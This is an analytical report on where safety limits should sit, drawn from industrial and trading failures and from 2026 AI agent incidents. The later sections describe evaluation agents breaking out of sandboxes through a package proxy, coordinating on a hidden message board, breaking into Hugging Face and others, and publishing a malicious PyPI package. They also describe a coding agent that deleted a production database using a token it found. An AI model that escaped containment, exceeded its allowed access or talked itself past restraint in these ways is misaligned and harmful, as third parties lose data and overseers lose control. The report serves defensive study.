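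### Therac-25: removing a check that seemed redundant

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals and clinics in the United States and Canada installed 11 of them, and between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and government records.

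The Therac-25 could treat a patient with an electron beam or convert the beam into X-rays to reach deeper tissue. AECL's earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent beam-monitoring circuits and mechanical interlocks, which physically prevented an operation until the machine was in a safe state. For the Therac-25, AECL gave more of this work to software and decided not to duplicate all the hardware safeguards.

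At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed X-ray mode by mistake and quickly changed it to electron. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed corrections made during that time, which left parts of the machine set for different treatments. This happened to two patients in March and April 1986, and both died of their injuries. AECL measured the dose from the fault at 25,000 rads in the centre of the beam. The prescription for a later victim in Yakima, Washington, totalled 86 rads.

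After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, looked for the same fault in a Therac-20 used for teaching. Whenever a new class of students started on the machine, its fuses blew and its breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week. Borger found that the students were triggering the same software error when they edited the settings in unusual ways. On the Therac-20 the error was only a nuisance, because the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

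The two machines shared a software error, and the one with independent limits hurt nobody. Accidents rarely provide such a close comparison. But the limits also hid the error. When fuses blew, people replaced them and carried on, while AECL reused software routines from the Therac-20 in a machine without the same protection. Similarly, if a payment service silently refuses oversized refunds, a shop might conclude that its agent never makes such mistakes and connect the agent to another service that has no cap. Someone therefore has to read the refusals and find out what caused them.

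AECL's confidence had little basis. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and gave no justification for putting the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion. When a clinic in Vancouver added its own interlock, AECL called it redundant, as Meyer might have, but other users of the machine disagreed.

The Yakima overdose in January 1987 came from a different error. The software checked the position of a part of the machine whenever a counter was not zero. It added one to the counter on each pass, but the counter could not hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator happened to press a button during one of those passes. Fixing only the Tyler error would not have prevented this overdose, but an independent limit on the beam doesn't depend on anyone predicting the error.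 AECL eventually added a hardware circuit that shuts the machine down after a single excessive pulse.

Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the Therac-25 accidents on one cause, and they also criticise AECL's software practices and slow response to early reports. A safeguard at the point of harm can also fail. The Therac-25 had chambers to measure the dose, but the concentrated beam overwhelmed them and they gave a low reading. In *The Therac-25*, which revisits the case 30 years later, Leveson adds that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. A refund cap is similarly unreliable if it depends on a figure that the agent can edit.

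The comparison between the Therac radiation machine and AI agents works for limits that apply whoever the patient or customer is. The full-strength beam is never safe unless the part that converts it to X-rays is in place, and a refund should never exceed the original charge. The comparison doesn't help with deciding whether a particular customer deserves a $40 refund. It also fails when an agent reacts to the limit. The Therac's software repeated the same mistake and didn't try other ways to turn on the beam, whereas an agent might get around a refund limit, for example by splitting the refund into smaller ones.

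### Knight Capital and the market access rule

US law requires brokers, the firms that send stock orders to exchanges, to keep their own limits on trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted this requirement, Rule 15c3-5 or the market access rule, in November 2010. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains that a broker must have controls reasonably designed to stop erroneous orders and orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset credit or capital threshold. The rule applies even when customers direct their own trading through the broker's connection, so the broker can't rely on the customer's software alone. The broker must also review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them each year.

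Knight Capital, a large US broker, already had to follow this rule when it lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012. The loss began during an ordinary software update, when a technician copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The eighth server still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused a setting that had once switched that function on. Knight had also moved the step that counted completed shares, so the old function could no longer detect when to stop.

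That morning, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server. Over 45 minutes Knight's system sent millions of orders, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion by mistake.

Knight had checks against erroneous orders earlier on the path, in its customer interface, its order management system and its system for internal trades. They didn't catch the problem because the 212 orders were genuine and the fault arose after the orders had passed through these checks. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass this information to the router. The SEC pointed out that Knight had no control to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

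Several other safeguards came close to working. Knight's system sent staff 97 emails about the underlying error before the market opened, but they weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders, so exceeding it didn't block any. The main risk monitor relied on a person to watch it and remember the limits.

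Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The rule had not protected Knight, because the firm's software lacked a control that the rule required.

The chain of components between an agent and a resource could fail in a similar way. The harness might correctly approve one $40 refund, and a faulty tool server might then send it 500 times. Every upstream check would have worked, as Knight's did. A payment service that totals the refunds against each charge would stop after the first.

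But the rule is an imperfect precedent for limits at the final resource, because it applies to brokers, which are upstream of the exchange where trades take place. The SEC put the duty on the last gatekeeper before the market, which has information about its customers' credit that an exchange may lack. For agents, this supports a limit at the point where requests leave each company as much as one at the resource. The incentives may also differ. Knight lost its own money, whereas a payment service might lose nothing when a shop's agent refunds the wrong customer. The SEC acted partly because a broker's mistakes can hurt others, and Knight's trades moved the prices of dozens of stocks.

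### Citigroup: some blocks held

Knight shows what happens when the last control is missing. A trading error at Citigroup's London business on May 2, 2022 is a better example of partial success, because several controls worked and the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) records how much each one stopped.

A trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed the value into the field for the number of units. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

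| Point on the path | What happened | Value still able to proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings in the order-entry system | The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden | $444 billion |
| Two hard blocks in the same system | Stopped $248 billion | $196 billion |
| First checks in the trading system | Blocked seven orders, worth about $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Four controls during trading | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion | About $26 billion |
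| The trader's cancellation, 14 minutes after the order | Stopped the rest | $1.4 billion already sold |

The controls and the cancellation together stopped more than 99% of the mistaken order. Even so, Citigroup sold about 24 times as much as the trader had intended and lost $48 million. At the same time, several European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes.

The hard blocks worked far better than the warnings. The trader received 711 warning messages in one box, which showed only the first 18 lines without scrolling. An agent might read all 711 lines, but if it can dismiss a warning, the warning depends on the agent's judgment, which may be faulty. A limit meant to contain an agent must be one the agent can't override.

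The most important missing control was also the simplest, a hard limit on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but the London desk had none. London limited each order within a basket to $2 billion, which the FCA judged too high. The average order in the mistaken basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so a typical order could pass. In principle, 349 orders just under the limit could have totalled nearly $700 billion. The shop's $100 approval rule also fails to limit the total.

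Limits can also become outdated. Citigroup had loosened a key control in its trading system when markets became volatile at the start of the COVID pandemic, and it failed to review whether the new setting was still effective. Human monitoring did little to help. One team didn't escalate the 284 alerts it received, and another sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

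The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK regulator responsible for the soundness of banks, fined it a further £33,880,000 (*Final Notice*, 2024).

This case is encouraging for agents because later controls caught much of what earlier ones had let through. They could not detect that the trader had meant $58 million, only that the orders were too large or were behaving strangely in the market. It is less encouraging that stopping the rest depended on the trader, an honest person who wanted to undo a mistake and cancelled the order within minutes. A manipulated agent may not try to undo its actions, and an agent that works overnight may have nobody watching it. The trader also had time to act because the algorithm spread its sales over the day, whereas a payment service that sends refunds instantly gives its customers no time to stop a mistaken one.

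### What official guidance asks of resource owners

NIST's publications give resource owners much less specific instructions than the financial regulators do. In a short passage of *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), Rose and colleagues discuss AI and other software agents that manage network security. They warned that an attacker might trick such an agent into doing something the attacker had no permission to do. They also worried that an agent might need only an API key, a fixed code that identifies a program, where a person would have to prove their identity in several ways. They considered how these agents should authenticate themselves an open issue. They recommended regular retuning to reduce mistaken decisions, but the passage doesn't propose separate limits on the effects of an agent's requests.

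The general zero trust tenets come closer, because an organisation that follows them checks authority before each session and applies least privilege. But the check may happen in a gateway directly in front of the resource, at the boundary of a group of resources or in a shared portal. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that a gateway for a group may be unable to protect each resource individually. A company could therefore adopt one of their recognised designs and still have a payment service with no refund cap. It also doesn't have to adopt any of them. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, a practical guide written with 24 collaborators, describes examples that businesses can choose to follow and has no legal force.

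In 2026, NIST was still collecting views on AI agents. The public comments that Riggs and colleagues summarised support layers of defence in general, but they place no duty on the owner of a database or payment service. They also do not settle whether the final layer should be a gateway or the resource itself.

The UK regulators were far more exact with Citigroup. The FCA identified the missing limit on the whole basket, the $2 billion setting that was too high, and the warning box that a trader could dismiss without reading. To set equally exact limits for agents, the owner of a payment service has to work from the service's own records, starting with the largest refund and the largest daily total it would ever have good reason to pay.

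## How did upstream containment fail in the 2026 AI evaluations?

In July 2026, when a control kept agents at OpenAI off the internet, they looked for other routes and found several. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In response, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had also entered outside companies' systems.

These failures all happened during cybersecurity evaluations, in which a developer has a model attack practice targets to measure how dangerous it could be. The tests depend heavily on upstream containment because the developer wants the agent to attack as well as it can without reaching real systems.

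### OpenAI's controls, from the inside out

The evaluation, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, the agent must exploit a weakness in software and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some may be impossible. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that stop its public models from hacking, so containment depended on the test environment and the models' restraint.

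The innermost boundary, the sandbox, failed. On July 9, an agent gained root access (full control) on the virtual machine that contained its sandbox. A second agent did the same later that night.

The second agent then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network control blocked the connection. OpenAI had designed this control to be separate from the sandbox, so taking over the sandbox's machine didn't disable it. This was the clearest success in the chain, but the control covered only direct connections.

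The indirect route was a package proxy. Agents often need software packages, which are code that programmers publish for others to use. OpenAI didn't want each sandbox to contact the public package libraries, so it ran its own copy of Artifactory, a JFrog program that fetches packages on the agents' behalf. The proxy was partly a safety measure, but it needed internet access to fetch packages. Agents exploited flaws in Artifactory to make it send other requests for them, which bypassed the network control on the sandbox.

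Repairing the proxy did not contain the agents. They first reached the internet through it on May 26, and on June 26 they used a different flaw to gain administrator access to it. OpenAI took the proxy offline on July 5 and the next day started a rebuilt version with the known routes blocked. Three early attempts to get out through the new version failed, but shortly after midnight on July 8, agents got out again and went on to exploit a previously unknown flaw. Willison (2026) noted that JFrog's release notes for a later version of Artifactory credit OpenAI with finding eight flaws. Fixing flaws one at a time still left the agents able to reach the proxy and the proxy able to reach the internet. After the breach, OpenAI removed Artifactory from this environment.

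#### The shared credential

OpenAI also meant to isolate the agents from one another, but it had given many of them the same Artifactory credential. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. They didn't need to hack anything, because the credential let them write files that other agents could read. In June, starting with the same credential, agents gained administrator access through a flaw in how Artifactory renewed tokens.

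OpenAI removed the shared credential from new test runs during the July repairs, and the rebuild wiped the notes. By July 8, agents had found a way to leave messages without the credential.

OpenAI brought in three outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the new message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. These numbers are approximate because the investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of the material.

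The agents shared a message board, so one that found a way out could tell hundreds of others. This weakened the isolation between agents, which should have limited the damage from any one escape. On July 10, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the rest.

#### The models' own restraint

The last upstream control was the model's judgment, which the agents' written reasoning shows worked to some extent. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" but added that it still had a goal to reach. Another paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems, until a fellow agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Agents often gave weight to goals from other agents, although those agents had no authority over them.

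Much of the attack also rested on the agents' mistaken belief about the automatic scorer. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked, whereas Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the test solutions. The agents had worked out how to generate the flags within hours of setting up the message board. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained each flag in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so breaking into Hugging Face could not have raised their scores.

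Hugging Face became a target because agents guessed that it might hold useful information, which makes it harder to predict what outside systems an agent might attack. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend) as of security.

### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had several chances to stop the activity before July 8.

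| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident remained unaware of the board's significance |
| June 27 | OpenAI's security monitoring | An agent scanning the internal network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the evaluation continue |
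| July 5 | OpenAI's monitoring | A failure of Artifactory, which led staff to find unauthorised administrator access | OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and resumed the evaluations on July 7 |
| By July 13 | Hugging Face | An intruder in its production systems | Hugging Face cut off the intruder and disclosed the attack on July 16 |
| July 19 | OpenAI's security monitoring | Unusual activity involving Artifactory's credentials | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

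The June 27 alert is the most instructive case. The monitoring worked, and the responders correctly concluded that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into other parts of the network. They had the evidence they needed but let the run continue. On July 5, the people in charge treated the problem mainly as compromised software, repaired the software, and restarted the tests that had compromised it.

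The July 19 alert came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended and concerned different activity. By then the agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems, where they gained administrator access to a cluster, a group of machines managed together. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), another internal model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential that same day. Deleting the earlier agents' accounts would not have prevented this, because whoever holds a signing key can make new credentials.

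On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, it contacted Hugging Face again about stolen credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the attacker had taken them. The software developer Simon Willison points out that this exchange is how OpenAI learned it was responsible for the intrusion.

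### What happened downstream

Before attacking Hugging Face, the agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left accessible without a login. They gained root access inside that customer's container, an isolated environment for running one program, and used it as a base instead of attacking directly from OpenAI's network. They didn't get from there into Modal's platform or other customers' containers, and Modal confirmed that its isolation had held. That isolation limited the damage to one customer's environment, but it didn't stop the agents from using that environment to attack somebody else.

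The agents entered Hugging Face through a service that opens datasets people upload. Because the service handles files from strangers, its owners couldn't assume that the sender was honest. Their list of allowed web addresses limited where a dataset could load data from online, but not which files it could read on the machine doing the loading, so a malicious dataset could expose that machine's passwords and keys. A second flaw let the agents run their own commands.

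From July 11 to July 13, agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets. They gained root access on at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Less than 13 hours after running code on one worker, they had administrator or machine-level access in several clusters.

A credential with excessive rights partly explains this speed. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises the victim's report, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to the summary, one stolen credential gave the agent full administrator rights in several internal clusters. The credential belonged to a connector that the clusters shared, and someone had mistakenly placed the connector's account in a group with unlimited rights.

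OpenAI's account confirms that an agent took a connector secret from Hugging Face's access-management tool and used it to list about 54 destinations. It describes the resulting access more narrowly than Hugging Face's account does, as administrator-equivalent but read-only access to one cluster, and describes a separate intrusion into another cluster. The accounts differ on how much access the credential gave, but in both accounts that access extended well beyond the machine where the agent found the credential.

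Credentials with narrower permissions limited the attack more effectively. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, the less active of the two models in the attack, took temporary credentials from another worker. They let it read information about that worker and its machine, but Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. The systems didn't have to recognise an attack to refuse these requests, because the credentials didn't cover them.

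Other parts of Hugging Face were also unaffected. The company says the agents accessed five customer datasets, which appeared to be connected to the tests, according to a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). It found no effect on other public models, datasets or packages. One agent proposed a change to a private code repository, but nobody merged it. It isn't possible to tell how much Hugging Face's controls limited the damage and how much the agents' narrow interest in their tests did. An attacker who wanted to damage the public models might have tried harder to reach them.

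#### Detection at Hugging Face

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. Its monitoring uses a language model to sort security signals, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the combination of those signals with revealing the attack. But the system was slow to get a person involved, and accounts differ on why. According to TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, the system connected the signals but then failed to alert the staff on call. noze blames a failure to connect the signals during the attack. In both accounts, as at OpenAI, the warning existed before anyone acted on it. Much of the attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

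Upstream safeguards then hindered the victim's investigation. Hugging Face wanted AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face had to run an openly available model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines instead. The model provider had only the text of the request, while Hugging Face had the evidence that it was the victim, so the argument that upstream components have the best context doesn't hold in this case.

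### Anthropic's models and the open connection

Anthropic's models could reach the internet without breaking out of their test environment. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the tests, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left the test machines connected. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access and didn't specify which systems they were allowed to attack. As at OpenAI, the models ran without the safeguards used in released versions.

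Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes what the company found in about 141,000 test runs. In one case, the made-up company that Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the practice target, so it attacked the real company. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

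In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, whose records its first search had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried and failed to abort its task, then broken into outside systems. A simple control, such as a working way to abort, might have helped. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

The models mostly used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords and opening pages that required no login. Better controls at the affected companies could have stopped some of these attacks even after upstream containment had failed. When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents, it had reached two of the three affected organisations. Unlike Hugging Face, neither had detected an attack.

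#### The package on PyPI

Claude Mythos 5 caused what Anthropic considers the most worrying incident. It found instructions in the test environment telling a fictional company's staff to install a Python package that didn't exist. It then decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software.

PyPI requires an email address to open an account, and Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address. It tried and failed to find money for a number, so it couldn't get an address that way. PyPI also blocks addresses from some disposable email services, but Mythos 5 found a free service that PyPI hadn't blocked, opened a PyPI account and uploaded the package.

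The email block has the weakness Saltzer and Schroeder identified in lists of forbidden things. PyPI could instead accept only approved email services, but this would shut out many honest programmers with unusual addresses. An email address is also weak evidence of what someone intends to upload.

PyPI's automated security removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The scanner's environment held credentials that the malicious code could read, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the company's database. Removing the package limited the number of victims but couldn't undo what it had already done. The security company needed its own protection, such as keeping useful credentials off the scanner.

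Besides these four incidents, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported one from its own testing of Mythos 5. Anthropic also mentions cybersecurity incidents that other companies had recently disclosed, and it recreated parts of them in later tests of its models.

#### Was it an operational failure?

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure." The models had received false information about their environment and repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. If Anthropic's judgment was right, the remedy was mostly to disconnect the test machines and check them properly.

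In September, Anthropic withdrew this judgment, saying it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers had since shown individual results from the Mythos 5 run to fresh copies of the model, without the preceding history. These copies were much more likely to read the results as signs of a real system, so the evidence was fairly easy to recognise for a model that wasn't already in the middle of an attack.

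The researchers also restarted the run from various points and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. Mythos 5 became more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now calls this biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. It also found recklessness.

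The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring, because it kept attacking in most of Anthropic's reruns. Opus 4.7 was easier to influence, and went ahead significantly less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A prompt that clearly listed the permitted targets might have prevented some of the harm, but the result for Mythos 5 shows that such a prompt is not reliable.

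Both judgments are partly true. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the machines had been offline as intended. The mistaken connection removed the only firm barrier and left the model's judgment as the main control. Someone who relies on upstream containment needs to ask about both the network settings and the model's behavior, because a laboratory that fixes its settings still has a model that may misbehave the next time one is wrong.

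### Victims who had never agreed to rely on anyone

The owner of a payment service can ask a shop about its harness, test the gateway's guarantees and refuse the shop's business if the answers are poor. Hugging Face had no such opportunity. OpenAI was one of its customers, but that gave Hugging Face no say in how OpenAI isolated its test agents. The security company that scanned the PyPI package had even less connection to the test. Mythos 5 wasn't targeting the company and had no information about it when it uploaded the package.

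These organisations depended on the laboratories' containment without having chosen to. In *An AI Security Facepalm*, the research firm Forrester calls this a new dependency and argues that model developers must prove their test environments can contain the abilities they deliberately expose. Such proof would help, but it would have to reach everyone whose systems an escaped agent might attack, which includes almost anyone with a server on the internet. The security writer Schneier raises the possibility of legal accountability instead, asking why OpenAI isn't facing charges under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A prosecution might make laboratories more careful, but it would come after the damage.

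Zero trust's problem with outside customers is worse with strangers on the internet, because a resource's owner can't inspect the strangers' upstream controls at all. The owner's own limits can also fail. Hugging Face had many, and the agents still got deep into its systems. The limits that held, such as the worker's narrow credential and Modal's separation of customers, restricted what an intruder could do after getting in and didn't depend on anyone at OpenAI doing their job properly.

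### How far the evidence applies to ordinary agents

A company using a commercial coding assistant is in a different position from a laboratory testing an unreleased model. The agents in these incidents lacked production safeguards, and the replays described earlier suggest that these would have stopped much of the harmful activity. The developers had also told the models to hack something, and Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked for an attack.

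OpenAI's tests had other unusual features. The model that led the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. Some of the agents could reason for much longer than OpenAI's products allow, and agents were more likely to join the message board the more they reasoned. The tests also included 198 tasks that no model had solved, which made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

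Newer models may behave better, although the evidence is limited. In Anthropic's simulation of its misconfigured test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true here, so they might act differently on a real network. Even a 30% rate would be far too high for an operator with no other control.

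The early events in the OpenAI incident are harder to attribute to hacking tests. On May 8, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, which it couldn't open because it had no internet access. Nobody had asked this agent to attack anything, but after trying for a long time to find another solution, it tried to reach the internet through Artifactory. The attempt failed. In another training task, an agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular update time. The site offered no way to set the time, so the agent found a program with root access and used it to change the system.

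These examples show that a blocked office task can be enough to make an agent look for a way around its limits. They don't establish how often a customer's agent would do the same, because these agents were in training and lacked production safeguards. The shop's refund agent could face a blocked task on any working day, for instance when a customer demands a refund that the payment service has already refused.

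## What happens when a resource obeys every valid credential?

On April 24, 2026, an agent in ordinary commercial use hit a block in its task, which led it to delete a company's live database. Nobody had asked this agent to hack anything. The company, PocketOS, makes reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car rental businesses and kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. Its agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

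PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the software for testing changes, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway. It looked for a token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and sent Railway a single deletion request. The volume held the production database, the live one customers depended on. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups.

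The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the businesses reconstruct bookings made since then from Stripe payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer clients were missing from the restored database, but Stripe kept billing them.

### What the upstream controls missed

At least four things upstream might have prevented the request.

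| Upstream control | Why it did not stop the request |
|---|---|
| Written rules against guessing and destructive commands | The model received them as text, and no program enforced them |
| Cursor's safeguards | Unknown: they may have been off, or on and ineffective |
| The staging environment | It separated the test copy from the live one, but the token worked on both |
| The choice of token | PocketOS had created it to manage web domains, but it gave access to the whole account |

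The rule that the agent later quoted banned destructive commands in git, a program that records versions of code, unless the user asked for them. It didn't mention cloud storage. A person would probably understand that deleting a database is worse than anything the rule banned, and the agent wrote as much afterwards, but the rule hadn't stopped it.

Cursor's part is harder to judge because Crane's post doesn't give the approval settings PocketOS was using. The post quotes Cursor's documentation on guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production environments, and describes a mode that keeps the agent read-only until a person approves its plan. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented publicly when the data came back, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

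Crane relies heavily on a written "confession" in which the agent admitted that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that models can produce apologetic text to please the user. Anthropic had to withdraw a judgment about its own incidents after relying too much on what its models wrote about their beliefs. The agent's explanation is plausible, but the request itself, which both Crane and Railway published, is much better evidence.

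### One deletion, two routes

Railway's customers can delete a volume through the dashboard, a website, or through the API, which programs use. Deletions through the dashboard required confirmation and were then delayed for 48 hours, during which the customer could undo them, while deletions through the API took effect immediately.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's explanation on April 28 in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The request carried a valid token, so the API treated it like a request from any other program. Customers' scripts had always relied on the API to perform an authenticated request immediately. Abdelwahab argues that agents strain this arrangement because their interpretation of a task can drift from what their user meant. The API had no way to distinguish a developer's script from an agent using the developer's token.

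The API did limit the number of requests. Railway's *Public API*, as of December 2026, lists a limit of 10,000 an hour for customers on the Pro plan. Such a limit protects Railway's computers from overload, but one request was enough to delete everything PocketOS had stored on the volume.

A customer had run into the missing delay 11 days before PocketOS did. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) described trying to fix a database with two conflicting volumes and deleting the wrong one through the API. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard and that the API "bypasses this safeguard". At least one person at Railway therefore knew about the gap before the PocketOS deletion. The employee presented it as documented behaviour, and Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* did warn in mid-April that the request permanently deletes a volume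 and all its data. But a warning helps only if the caller reads it, and PocketOS's agent wrote that it hadn't.

### The repair and the recovery

Within days, Railway extended its 48-hour delay on volume deletions to those made through the API. Railway's *Changelog #0288* gave the reason: "One curl shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database" (curl is a common program for sending web requests). Railway also began delaying the deletion of the backups.

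PocketOS got its data back on Sunday, April 26. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the company restored it 30 minutes after connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*), and Crane gives the same figure. But Crane had alerted Cooper on X within 10 minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. The restoration itself was quick, and most of the outage was spent reaching someone who could do it.

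The new 48-hour delay has caused some confusion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, from August 2026, a customer, meirelon, kept repeating deletions that Railway had already queued. The API had reported success without mentioning the delay, and the volumes were still there. An agent might also conclude that the deletion had failed and look for another way to delete the volume, so a resource that delays a request should tell the caller.

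The 48-hour delay applies when someone deletes a volume, but apparently not when someone wipes its contents. A reply to muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, gave this explanation after another customer lost data in May.

### Where Crane and Railway disagree

#### Token scopes

Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root" and that nothing warned PocketOS of this. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and that PocketOS's token had the broadest scope available. Abdelwahab conceded that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

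Railway is right that narrower tokens existed. Its *Public API Reference* described three types in August 2025. A reply to mariocodesforfun on Railway's forum pointed out that tokens also carry their owner's permissions. A team could therefore create one for a colleague with a restricted role.

Crane is more accurate about what a token can do within its boundary. Railway's tokens limit where a program may act, such as one project's staging environment, but its documentation lists no token that limits the kind of action. A token confined to staging would have protected the production volume. But PocketOS wanted to manage web domains for its services, presumably including the live ones, and a token for the production environment would probably have allowed the deletion too. According to the accepted answer in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, Railway still had no read-only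 tokens in August 2026. The answer suggested instructing the agent to ask permission first, a control that had already failed at PocketOS.

#### Backups

Crane complained that Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so deleting the volume deleted its backups too. Another customer, tlonny, had worried about this earlier in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. Abdelwahab answered that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and that the deletion had only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable.

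The recovery supports Railway's claim that a copy survived. But PocketOS couldn't find or restore that copy on its own, so for more than a day it had to work as though the data no longer existed. Other customers can't count on the same help. When antjanlaban asked for any copy that Railway's infrastructure might hold, the employee answered that the deletion was permanent. The employee mentioned a duplicate thread, so Railway may have helped elsewhere, but there is no recovery in this thread. In December 2026, Railway's *Backups* still warned customers that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

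#### Blame

Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the backup design. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token, along with a part of the API that lacked the delay. Cooper called that part "legacy", but Railway's documentation still listed that request as the way for customers to delete a volume.

Outside commentators mostly blamed the access that people had given the agent. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, called the deletion "an access control failure enabled by unconstrained autonomy" in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*. A legal commentary on Mondaq lists failures on both sides and treats Railway's quick repair as proof that the safeguard should have been in the API all along.

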